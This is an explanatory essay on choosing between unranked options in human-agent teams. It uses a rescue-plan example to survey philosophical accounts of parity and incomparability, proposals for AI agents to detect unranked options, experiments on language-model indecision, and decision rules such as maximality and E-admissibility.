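# How human-agent teams should choose when no option is clearly best

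## What does it mean for two options to be unranked?

Two options are unranked when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The idea comes from decision theory and the philosophy of value, where the usual examples are personal choices, such as between a career in law and one in music, or a week in Iceland and a week in Seoul. Human-agent teams also face unranked options. In these teams, at least one person and at least one artificial agent (a robot, or a program that selects and carries out actions) share a task and rely on each other's decisions. The human's role varies between teams. A human *in the loop* approves each decision before the agent acts on it. A human *on the loop* supervises while the agent acts and can override it. With the human *off the loop*, the agent decides and acts alone.

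Take a fire commander and a rescue robot who have two plans for entering a burning building. They score each plan from 0 to 1 on two criteria, victim survival and rescuer safety. Plan A is fast and dangerous and scores (0.8, 0.4). Plan B is slow and careful and scores (0.4, 0.8). To get one overall figure, they give survival a weight *w* and rescuer safety the remaining 1 − *w*:

score = *w* × survival + (1 − *w*) × safety

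Plan A then scores 0.4 + 0.4*w*, and plan B scores 0.8 − 0.4*w*. Suppose that a reasonable commander could set *w* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and that nothing about the fire, the law or the crew's training narrows this range of permissible weights. As *w* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, A's score rises from 0.56 to 0.64 and B's falls from 0.64 to 0.56. The scores are equal at 0.5, so B scores higher at permissible weights below 0.5 and A scores higher at those above it.

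A robot with *w* fixed at 0.55 would score A higher, 0.62 to 0.58. A commander could not tell from those scores alone that another acceptable weight would reverse the ranking.

### Preference and completeness

Decision theorists start from a relation, *x* ≽ *y*, which means the chooser considers *x* at least as good as *y*. The chooser *prefers* *x* to *y* when *x* ≽ *y* holds but *y* ≽ *x* does not, and is *indifferent* when both hold. The relation is *transitive* if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z* imply *x* ≽ *z*. It is *complete* if, for every pair of options, at least one of *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *x* holds. When preferences are incomplete, neither holds for at least one pair.

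Most formal work assumes completeness from the outset. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, trace the assumption through the classic foundations of expected utility, including Leonard Savage's, whose first axiom makes every pair of acts comparable. The assumption is attractive because it usually lets a modeller give each option a single number and choose the option with the highest. Single numbers can't represent incomplete preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

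Cailloux and Destercke think the evidence is against people having complete preferences. In one experiment they recount, people compared two programmes for a polluted beach, one that would clean it completely for $750,000 a year and another that would clean it partially for $250,000. When experimenters asked 104 people to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. They asked another 170 people to name the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and those answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases. If people had a settled ranking, the two procedures should agree. This disagreement is good evidence of incomplete preferences, but weaker evidence that the programmes themselves are unranked, since a person may just have failed to work out which is better.

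A natural way for the rescue team to do without completeness is to count one plan as better only if it scores higher at every permissible weight. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods of this kind, in which one option is "necessarily preferred" when every admissible model of the chooser's preferences ranks it at least as high as the other. The resulting relation is transitive, but it leaves A and B unranked.

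### The small improvement test

A and B could still be equal, a possibility the small improvement test is meant to rule out. Let A+ be a slightly better version of plan A, scoring (0.82, 0.42).

| Weight on survival | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The argument then runs:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
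2. A+ is better than A. (It is ahead by 0.02 at every weight.)
3. A+ is not better than B. (At *w* = 0.4 it still loses, 0.58 to 0.64.)
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts 3. So they are not equally good.

If *w* is fixed at exactly 0.5, A and B are equal at 0.60, and the improvement of 0.02 is enough to put A+ ahead. If *w* can vary over the whole permissible range, A would need to gain more than 0.08 on each criterion to beat B at every weight. Two options can therefore stay unranked after a small improvement to one of them, but not after a large enough one.

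The best-known version of the argument is Joseph Raz's, from 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses as its standard illustration. A person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. A slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The philosopher Ruth Chang, who named the argument, adds a condition in *Hard Choices* (2017): all the comparisons must be in the same respect. A+ meets this condition because it improves only survival and safety. Adding a cash bonus for the crew to plan A would not, because money was never among the criteria.

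In the classic example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France had to decide whether to stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or escape to Britain and join the Free French. In a chapter of *Value Incommensurability* (2022), edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome holds the option of staying fixed and varies the option of leaving. If the journey is easy and the student is likely to contribute a great deal, leaving is better. If the journey is very dangerous and likely to fail, staying is better. Neither option is definitely better in a range of cases between these, and within that range a slightly safer crossing still doesn't make leaving definitely better. Sartre concluded, more radically, that no reasons or values exist before the choice. Broome and Chang both use the example without accepting that conclusion.

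### Why are the options unranked?

Philosophers agree far more about the pattern than about its cause. In the rescue example, much of their disagreement is about what the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 represents.

The apparent lack of a ranking could be a margin of error. On this view, there is one correct weight and it ranks the plans, but the commander doesn't know what it is. If the correct weight is 0.47, for example, B scores 0.612, which is better than both A at 0.588 and A+ at 0.608. A commander who knew only that the weight lay between 0.4 and 0.6 would honestly report in the small improvement test that neither plan seemed better, before or after the improvement, even though the plans were ranked. The test alone cannot rule out this explanation, because it assumes that neither plan is better, when the commander may only be unable to tell which one is.

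Chang replies by looking for cases with nothing left to find out. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to her right now. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still does not taste better than the sorbet. Her own judgment is the authority on that question, so ignorance looks like a poor explanation of why she ranks neither above the other. The reply works well for desserts, but extending it to rescues takes a further step, since no commander has that sort of authority over how much a victim's survival counts against a firefighter's safety. Chang answers that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, and that this is the standard decisions require. Most philosophers who write on Sartre's student agree with her on the main point, according to Wang (2025) in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, which applies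 this literature to artificial agents. The student could know exactly what each choice would achieve and still find it hard.

Broome thinks the interval reflects vagueness in the word "better". Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. There are various acceptable ways to make "bald" precise, which philosophers call sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. If each permissible weight is a sharpening of "better plan", then "A is better than B" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is not definitely true. But on every sharpening A is better than B, worse or equal, so one of these three relations definitely holds, though it is indefinite which. Strictly, then, Broome would not let us say that neither plan is better, only that neither is *definitely* better. His view also weakens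 the small improvement test, because the test's first and third premises are no longer definitely true.

Broome once had a seemingly decisive argument for this view, based on a "collapsing principle": if B is definitely not better than A, but it is not definite that A is not better than B, then A is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so as a destination Ireland is definitely not better than France, while France might be better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

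What Broome relies on now is partly the observation that the unranked zone seems to have degrees. A+ is a better plan than A, and one expects it to stand somewhat better against B. Vagueness delivers that, because A+ beats B on more sharpenings than A does. If it is just a flat fact that neither plan is better than B, both have the same standing. (His other main argument concerns sequences of choices.)

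Raz argues that unranked options are *incomparable*, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them, so a weighted sum of survival and safety only appears to compare them. The lack of a common unit is not enough to establish this, because, as Chang points out, everyone can rank apple pie against a lifetime's achievement without one. Raz's stronger argument is that some goods depend on a refusal to compare. For example, a certain kind of companionship consists partly in refusing to consider a price for leaving a spouse for a month, so a person who would consider one does not have that companionship. This argument is persuasive about marriage but has less force for a commander whose job consists of trading risks to some people against risks to others, and who makes such comparisons all the time when the differences are large.

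Chang uses those large differences to argue for comparability. If plan A's survival score is lowered by 0.02 at a time, then by the time it reaches 0.38, B is better on both criteria and the comparison is trivial. Going back up the chain, each plan differs only slightly from the one before, and on only one criterion. Chang thinks a step that small can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, and concludes that the original A is comparable with B as well. In this example, though, one step does end B's ranking above A. A plan scoring (0.66, 0.4) loses to B at every permissible weight, while one scoring (0.68, 0.4) narrowly wins at *w* = 0.6. Chang can accept that B stops ranking above A at that step, provided that the two plans are still comparable in some other way. Critics doubt the principle that small steps can't make plans incomparable. Elson has asked whether the argument is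 a version of the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which a series of seemingly harmless steps leads to an absurd result.

If two options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls *parity*. She explains it by looking at the size of the difference in value and at which option, if either, it favours. When one option is better, the difference has some size and favours that option. When two options are equal, the difference is zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference is more than zero but still favours neither. For example, sorbet and pie can be delicious in quite different ways without the difference favouring either. Chang thinks parity seems strange only to people who assume that value must behave like length or weight.

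Chang argues against Broome, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, that an arbitrary ruling can settle a case of vagueness but not a hard case. If someone declares a borderline man bald, the matter is settled. If the commander declares, for no reason, that *w* is 0.55 and A is therefore the better plan, whether A really is better remains as open as before. Defenders of the vagueness view answer that the remaining doubt comes from high stakes, or from knowing that a colleague might have ruled the other way. Chang replies with the example of a teacher comparing two children's finger paintings, where little is at stake but a ruling still doesn't make one painting more beautiful. The example answers the point about stakes, but it relies on the reader's intuition that the ruling leaves something open, which Broome's supporters may well not share.

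In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) give the account that fits the rescue example most directly. They treat the interval as a range of weights that a chooser may adopt without error. Each weight produces a complete ordering of the options, and several orderings are permissible. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering places it higher, because then everyone ought to prefer it. Two options are equally good if every permissible ordering ties them. When the orderings disagree, the options are unranked. Rabinowicz had earlier defined parity in nearly these terms, as the case in which one may prefer either option, so readers who find Chang's relation obscure can use this account to understand it.

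The account also allows for degrees within the unranked zone. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 count equally, A beats B over half of the range and A+ beats B over 62.5% of it. A plan scoring (0.87, 0.47) would beat B over about 94%, and Hájek and Rabinowicz would call it *almost better* than B. Broome's argument from degrees is therefore much weaker, since permissible orderings also produce degrees without any vagueness in "better". The percentages deserve little trust, however. Hájek and Rabinowicz choose how much each ordering counts to fit value judgments they already accept, so the percentages reflect those judgments and can't be used to justify them. There is also no obvious reason why 0.4 should be permissible and 0.39 not. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow that the edges of the range may be vague, so their view keeps a little of Broome's.

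Nothing above shows which account is right, and the example cannot, because it stipulates that several weights are permissible. But which account is right affects what a commander should do. If the difficulty is ignorance, a commander with time to spare should keep looking for the correct weight. On the other accounts, there is no correct weight to find, and Chang holds that the chooser may settle the matter by committing to an option.

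### Three other kinds of difficulty

Uncertainty about facts can make a choice hard even when the weights are settled. If *w* is fixed at 0.5 but the robot cannot see behind a door, it might estimate survival under plan A at anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The score for A would then range from 0.35 to 0.65, against 0.60 for B. Pushing a camera through the door could resolve this uncertainty, but not the original choice, where the team already knows all four scores and only the weight is open. Real rescues will usually involve both problems, and more scouting helps only with the uncertainty about facts.

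Disagreement between people is also different from finding two options unranked. If the commander insists on *w* = 0.6 and the medical officer on 0.4, the commander prefers A by 0.64 to 0.56 and the medical officer prefers B by the same margin. Each has complete preferences, and neither finds the choice hard. But a commander working alone can find A and B unranked. The two situations are easy to confuse because the same mathematics describes both. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare their permissible orderings to the members of a jury, and suggest that a torn individual is like someone with conflicting jurors in her head. But people can also disagree because one of them is wrong. An officer who sets *w* at 0.9 will disagree with nearly everyone, and that disagreement is not evidence that the plans are unranked.

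Two options can be unranked without creating a moral dilemma, in which the agent fails to do something she ought to do whatever she chooses. Iceland and Seoul, for example, are both good holidays, and choosing between them need not involve any wrong. The standard example of a dilemma is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her options may well be equally bad, in which case the horror comes from having two equally strong obligations and being unable to meet both. James Griffin warns that what a person gives up may be irreplaceable even when the option she takes is clearly better. Someone who much prefers vanilla can still be sorry to miss the chocolate, so regret is poor evidence that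 two options were unranked.

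## How can an agent tell that options are unranked?

The robot with *w* fixed at 0.55 takes plan A, just as it would if the choice were easy. Current AI agents cannot tell unranked options from options that are equal or ranked, which Wang calls the *Identification Problem*. Wang's argument, set out in 2025 and revised in 2026, rests on how these agents choose. An agent with several objectives *optimises*, meaning that it searches for the best option available. Engineers have two basic ways to define "best". They can fix a weight for each objective and add up the results into one number, which is called *scalarisation*. Or they can have the agent list every option that is *Pareto-undominated*, meaning that no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Wang argues that neither method can identify an unranked pair.

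### Scalarisation

One of Wang's main examples is the planner in a self-driving car. At every time step, the planner gives each candidate path a single score, which combines weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios and adjusting until the car drives reliably. Nobody claims that the resulting weights give the correct ethical trade-off between, say, a passenger's time and a pedestrian's risk. A slightly higher weight on safety might have been just as defensible and led to a different path. The planner can't detect this, because its design assumes a complete ranking and the scores settle every comparison once the weights are set.

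Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, had already drawn a stronger conclusion from the same feature of AI systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to a single number.
2. Some options are on a par in Ruth Chang's sense, and single numbers cannot represent parity.
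3. So there are choices that AI cannot resolve, and a person has to commit to one of the options.

If this is right, it counts against the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. It also counts against Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching them choose. Goodman thinks people partly form their preferences as they choose, so before the choice there is no finished reward function to learn.

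Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is supposed to be fair to men and women. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three of the conditions behind them can't in general all be met at once. Goodman concludes that some of the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. The proof shows only that each definition gives up something another one keeps. This is also true of many pairs where one option is clearly better, so the proof doesn't establish Goodman's conclusion.

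The step from 2 to 3 is also too quick. A single number cannot represent an unranked pair, but a set of numbers can, as the range of permissible weights does in the rescue example, and a machine can store a set. Goodman has found a limit on single-number objectives, which is narrower than a limit on AI. Wang agrees with him about current agents but objects that he considers only two kinds of machine learning, wrote before ChatGPT and makes no constructive proposal. (Wang treats forming a preference once an unranked pair has turned up as a separate difficulty, the Resolution Problem.)

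### Pareto fronts

An agent can list the Pareto-undominated options, or *Pareto front*, without using weights. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each policy, discarded the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Wang does not object to this use of the method, which goes wrong only if someone assumes that the remaining options are all unranked.

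Suppose the rescue team has a third plan, C, which scores (0.5, 0.5). C is safer for the rescuers than A and saves more victims than B, so it is Pareto-undominated, and the Pareto front doesn't distinguish it from A and B. But C's overall score is 0.5 whatever the weight, while A and B both score at least 0.56 at every permissible weight, so no reasonable commander would choose C. C would score higher than A only at weights below 0.25, and higher than B only at weights above 0.75, all of which are outside the permissible range.

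In Wang's more extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto-undominated, because preventing the Holocaust provides no cake. The Pareto front also cannot distinguish unranked options from equal ones. If 0.5 were the only correct weight, A and B would be equal, but the front would be the same.

### Entropy and forced choices

An agent's hesitation might also indicate that options are unranked. Many agents that learn by trial and error give each action a probability, and *policy entropy* measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. A 50/50 split between two actions has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, while a 90/10 split has about 0.47. Wang objects that probabilities also spread out when options are equally good or the agent is uncertain about facts, so high entropy does not distinguish unranked options from these cases.

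Options can also be unranked when entropy is low. Suppose the robot converts scores into probabilities with a standard formula, set so that each 0.01 of lead multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With *w* at 0.55, A leads by 0.04 and the robot chooses it about 98% of the time, so entropy is very low even though A and B are unranked. With *w* at 0.5, the robot chooses each plan half the time, but only because it treats them as equal.

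Records of human choices also don't show whether the options were ranked. Developers often train AI systems on choices that people make between two options, and infer from them what people value. Wang points out that someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. The record is the same in all three cases.

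Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what an observer would infer from repeated forced choices. They assume that a person has two utilities in mind and, when she has to choose, combines them with a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. The probability that she chooses *x* over *y* is then approximately

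Φ( average lead of *x* ÷ (τ × |lead on criterion 1 − lead on criterion 2|) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of her weight.

For example, a commander's weight on survival might average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A's lead over B then averages 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so she chooses A about 66% of the time. A's lead over C averages 0.108, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so she practically always chooses A. None of these choices is a mistake, because a reasonable person could accept any weight she is at all likely to use. But an observer who assumes one fixed utility plus random error would conclude that she slightly prefers A to B and often makes mistakes.

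Benavoli and colleagues want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable, an answer generally not allowed in the data used to align AI systems. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale. Respondents would need conceptual training to tell "unranked" from "equal" and from "not sure", and a small group of trained experts would not represent the public. A survey could partly avoid this problem by asking people to compare A with B and then A+, a slightly improved A, with B, which they could do without knowing the concept. Their answers would help to separate unranked pairs from equal ones, but not from pairs whose ranking they don't know.

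### The unanimity ensemble

Wang's remedy borrows Hájek and Rabinowicz's comparison of permissible orderings to the members of a jury. Engineers already use *ensembles*, groups of models whose outputs they combine, usually by some kind of vote. Wang replaces the vote with a requirement of unanimity. As an algorithm for comparing two options, the proposal comes to this:

1. Choose several sets of weights that cover the permissible range, and build one reward model for each.
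2. Score both options with every model.
3. If every model scores the same option higher, the agent prefers that option.
4. If every model scores them equally, the agent is indifferent.
5. In any other case, the options are unranked.

With three models, at weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the rescue plans come out as follows.

| Pair | Higher at 0.4 | Higher at 0.5 | Higher at 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
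| A and B | B | tie | A | unranked |
| A+ and A | A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ preferred |
| A+ and B | B | A+ | A+ | unranked |
| A and C | A | A | A | A preferred |
| B and C | B | B | B | B preferred |

The ensemble gives the right result for C, which the Pareto front did not. It also passes the small improvement test, because it ranks A+ above A but not above B. An ordinary majority vote would fail that test, since two of the three models rank A+ above B.

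These results depend on the range of weights, which the ensemble takes as given. With a single weight, the method becomes scalarisation and never finds an unranked pair. If the range covers everything from 0 to 1, the method becomes a test of Pareto dominance, and C is again unranked against A and B. Someone still has to make the value judgment that the driving engineers made when they tuned their weights, but can now give a range instead of a single figure.

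Wang imagines ethics experts who agree on everything, including that no single set of weights is correct. These experts could supply the range. Members of a real panel are more likely to give one weight each, and a range built from those weights may reflect only that the members disagree or that some of them are mistaken. It would be better to ask each member for the lowest and highest weight she could accept, because her answer would describe her own view of what is permissible.

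Some results depend more than others on the exact edges of the range. A and B both beat C by enough that a small error in the range would not change the result. But a plan at (0.89, 0.49), which is 0.09 better than A on both criteria, beats B by only 0.65 to 0.64 at *w* = 0.4, so the ensemble ranks it above B. If the range started at 0.38, the plan would lose to B there by 0.642 to 0.648, and the two would be unranked. Nobody could confidently defend 0.4 over 0.38 as the lower edge. It would be sensible for the agent to report the weight at which the ranking flips, here 0.3875, along with its result, so that a person can see how close the call was.

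The ensemble resembles *robust optimisation*, an established method for choosing when some quantity is uncertain, but the two give different answers. A common version of robust optimisation picks the option whose worst score is highest. Over the permissible weights, the worst score is 0.56 for both A and B and 0.58 for A+. This version therefore treats A and B as equal and picks A+ over B because of a small improvement, which is wrong if A and B are unranked.

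Wang distinguishes the two methods mainly by their assumptions. Engineers who use robust optimisation assume that a correct weight exists but that they don't know it, while those who use an ensemble assume that there is none, even with full information. This difference is real but doesn't appear in the calculation. An ensemble built from guesses at a single correct weight would also show A and B as unranked, so engineers have to decide what the range of weights represents before they build the ensemble.

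The amount of computation depends on what the agent must repeat for each set of weights. With two criteria and a weighted sum, two models are enough, one at each end of the range, because the difference between two plans' scores changes linearly with *w*. A planner with five weights, each with a minimum and maximum, has 32 corner combinations, which are still quick to check. The computation becomes heavy when the agent must search for its best plan or train separately for each set of weights. Wang expects an ensemble to take more time and resources than a single model but has not tested one, and thinks identifying unranked options matters most where choices are neither very frequent nor very urgent.

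Is it worth building agents that can tell when options are unranked? Wang argues that we would distrust Sartre's student if he had found his choice easy, and that we may reasonably distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. Wang also concedes that people have relied on ordinary software for decades without requiring this of it. That seems right for a route planner, but it is less reassuring for an agent that makes many kinds of decisions with little supervision, where nobody has checked in advance which trade-offs its weights will settle.

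### Can language models identify unranked options?

Large language models are a harder case for Wang's argument, because they do not obviously optimise over options at all. Ask a recent one about Sartre's student and it will probably reply that the choice is hard and explain why, as Wang acknowledges. Wang still denies that language models identify unranked options, for several reasons:

- A language model predicts text. When it recommends Lisbon it is playing the part of someone choosing, and it has no stake of its own in good seafood or a cheaper trip.
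- Developers do train these models to balance several goals, such as accuracy and harmlessness, but the training settles the trade-offs in advance through a single reward.
- A model might learn to predict which choices people call hard. That would be a forecast of human behaviour, and the data for it barely exist.
- Studies that treat language models as decision-makers either assume complete preferences or look for conflicts between principles, and two principles can conflict even when one option is clearly better.

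*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness as always answering with one of the options on the menu, so a model that replied "neither is better" would count as failing to comply.

Some experiments let models decline to pick an option. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and the model could choose to flip a coin instead. People given the same option used it across most of the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin most often, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. At a very high temperature, which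 makes responses more random, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always chose the coin, but much of their output was gibberish.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models had been indecisive before training. Afterwards they often were, but usually in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their indecisive answers came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models had to predict each person's decisions from the patient descriptions alone. The best model matched 66% of decisions, and a simple decision tree trained on the same data matched 64%. Still, the result suggests that showing a model examples of human indecision may not teach it when to hesitate.

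Models also rarely decline to answer when a dilemma has only two options. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), seven of nine models abstained on at most 0.2% of dilemmas put to them directly, while Gemma 2 9B abstained on 12.4% and Llama 3.1 8B on 17.0%. Abstentions included refusals and unusable answers, and the rate depended heavily on the type of question. Gemma abstained on 99.2% of one set of yes/no questions. Such a large difference probably has more to do with safety training than with how the options compare.

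DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, found that some models do hold back when they can pass a decision to a human. A model first predicted what a person had done or decided, such as whether a hotel guest had cancelled. It was then shown its prediction and could either act on it or hand the decision to a human. The researchers also told the model how often a simple rule got such cases right. Qwen3.5-9B handed over about half of its decisions when told the rule was right 56% of the time, and fewer when the figure was higher. Llama 4 Maverick still handed over about half when told the rule was right 92% of the time.

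This is weak evidence that language models notice unranked options. The models had to judge whether their prediction was right, so when they passed a case on, they were expressing doubt about what the person had done. A model as cautious as Llama 4 Maverick might also pass many unranked choices on without noticing anything different about them.

Someone who hesitates between two options may still clearly prefer a third, which a two-option test would miss. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to the two original responses, and people and most models chose the compromise most often. In the rescue example, a compromise plan at (0.65, 0.65) would beat both A and B at every permissible weight.

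Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so it is hard to score a model's hesitation as right or wrong. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving four models lists of stated preferences and asking whether one item ranked above another. If *a* ranks above *b* and *b* above *c*, then *a* ranks above *c*. If no such chain connects two items in either direction, no ranking follows. In such cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often supplied a ranking anyway, or rejected the list as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and declared items incomparable when a longer search would have found a chain.

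All four models did badly when Hosseini and colleagues asked them to compare bundles where neither matched the other item by item. They ranked almost every such pair by each bundle's best item, even when one bundle held a single item and the other held twenty. Allowing the answer "not enough information" helped Gemini, but it led Claude to give that answer when the stated preferences settled the ranking. The task only partly resembles an unranked choice, because a comparison missing from a list may be a preference that exists but wasn't stated. But a model that cannot tell when a ranking follows from stated preferences is unlikely to do better when it also has to work out the preferences.

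Repeated forced choices might reveal more than a single answer does. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50, varying the wording and the order. On dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random error around one ranking could not explain the amount of inconsistency, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted new choices better. The effective number of rankings on these dilemmas ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human respondents.

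Conflicting rankings inside a single model resemble Wang's ensemble, but conflict alone doesn't show that options are unranked. Chawla and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked which of two American cities has more people. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in another, and OLMo 3 7B had an effective 4.86 rankings of city populations. The cities have a correct order, so the conflicting rankings are errors, yet a detector that relied on conflict alone would report Denver and New York as unranked. Wang's ensemble avoids this only because someone has already judged each of its weightings to be permissible, and nobody has done that for the rankings inside a language model.

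None of these experiments checks whether the model still hesitates after one option is made slightly better. That test would be easy to add. If A is improved slightly to A+, a model that treated A and B as equal should switch to A+, while one that treated them as unranked should not. Factual pairs such as the cities could serve as a control to show how much of the remaining hesitation is just confusion.

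## Which option may an agent take when none is best?

An agent that has found plans A and B unranked must still act on one of them. The usual advice is to take the best option, one at least as good as every other. Neither plan meets that condition, so the commander and the robot need a weaker rule for which plans they may take, and then a way to choose among them. For simplicity, suppose they know exactly what each plan would achieve and will face the choice only once.

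### Maximal options

In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen (2016) distinguishes *optimal* options from *maximal* ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no available alternative is better. An option can be maximal without being optimal only when some options are unranked. When two plans, A and B, are unranked and are the only options, both are maximal and neither is optimal. If we add a plan C that is worse than both, C is not maximal.

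In Sen's example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. A man called Ashraf can prevent only one. He may reason as far as anyone could and still find neither rescue at least as good as the other, although he can easily judge either loss less bad than the destruction of all of Syria. Sen concludes that Ashraf may sensibly save either the city or the people. Sen's point about the structure of the choice does not depend on this example, in which many readers will think a thousand lives clearly matter more than a city.

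A chooser may also have to decide while still thinking, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls "decisional inescapability". In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not work out which was better, though either was better than starving. The rescue team could make the same mistake. Suppose hesitating would lower victim survival by 0.1 under either plan. A delayed plan A, at (0.7, 0.4), is still unranked against B, but it is worse than a prompt plan A at every weight. The team may therefore choose either plan now, but it may not wait.

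Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, argues that being maximal is not enough to justify a choice. Jitendranath calls a choice "hard" when no option is rationally justified, and gives Sophie's choice between her two children as the clearest case. If a maximal option is always justified, then Sophie has a justified choice and her situation is not hard, which seems absurd. Jitendranath also shows that three claims cannot all be true:

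1. Some choices are hard.
2. A choice that includes a maximal option is not hard.
3. Adding an option to a choice that is not hard doesn't make it hard, as long as the choice between the new option and any option selected before is not hard either.

At least one option in any pair is maximal, so claim 2 implies that no choice between two options is hard. Claim 3 extends this to three options, then four, and so on until no choice is hard, which contradicts claim 1. Jitendranath gives up claim 2 to avoid the contradiction.

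Sen's defenders can instead give up claim 1 and say that choices are often hard in the everyday sense, because they are painful or leave the chooser torn, even though some option is permitted. Sophie's case doesn't count against this reply if her options are equally bad, because both are then optimal and the ordinary rule of taking a best option would also justify either choice.

### E-admissible options

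A more practical weakness of maximality is that it allows some plans no reasonable commander would choose. If plan D scores (0.57, 0.57), its overall score is 0.57 at every weight.

| Weight on survival | A | B | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | A and B |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 | A |

D is maximal, because A does not beat it at a weight of 0.4 and B does not beat it at a weight of 0.6. But D is never best, because the better of A and B always scores at least 0.60, more than D does. A commander can defend D against A only with a weight below 0.425 and against B only with a weight above 0.575, so she cannot defend it against both with a single weight.

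The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule that excludes D. An option is *E-admissible* (the E stands for "expectation") if it is best under at least one permissible probability. A and B are E-admissible and D is not. Levi applied a test of the same form to conflicting values and called it V-admissibility, but this section uses the first name for both. All E-admissible options are maximal, so Levi's rule never allows an option that Sen's excludes.

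*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with the same structure. One gamble pays 1 in the first of two states and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third option always pays 0.4. The probability of the first state could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. All three options are maximal, but the sure 0.4 is never best, because whatever the probability is, at least one of the gambles has an expected payoff of 0.5 or more.

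They also prove that when an option is never best, some lottery over the options that are sometimes best beats it at every permissible probability. (The proof needs a technical condition on the set of probabilities, which a range that includes its endpoints satisfies.) In the rescue example, a fair coin toss between A and B averages 0.6 on each criterion, while D scores 0.57. Any lottery between A and B that gives each more than a one-in-eight chance also beats D at every permissible weight. So if the team is willing to draw lots and judge them by their average score, D is no longer even maximal.

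A commander might still like D because it avoids the score of 0.4 that A or B would give one of the groups. But then she doesn't really accept the weighted sum, which doesn't account for balance between the groups. She should change the formula before applying either rule.

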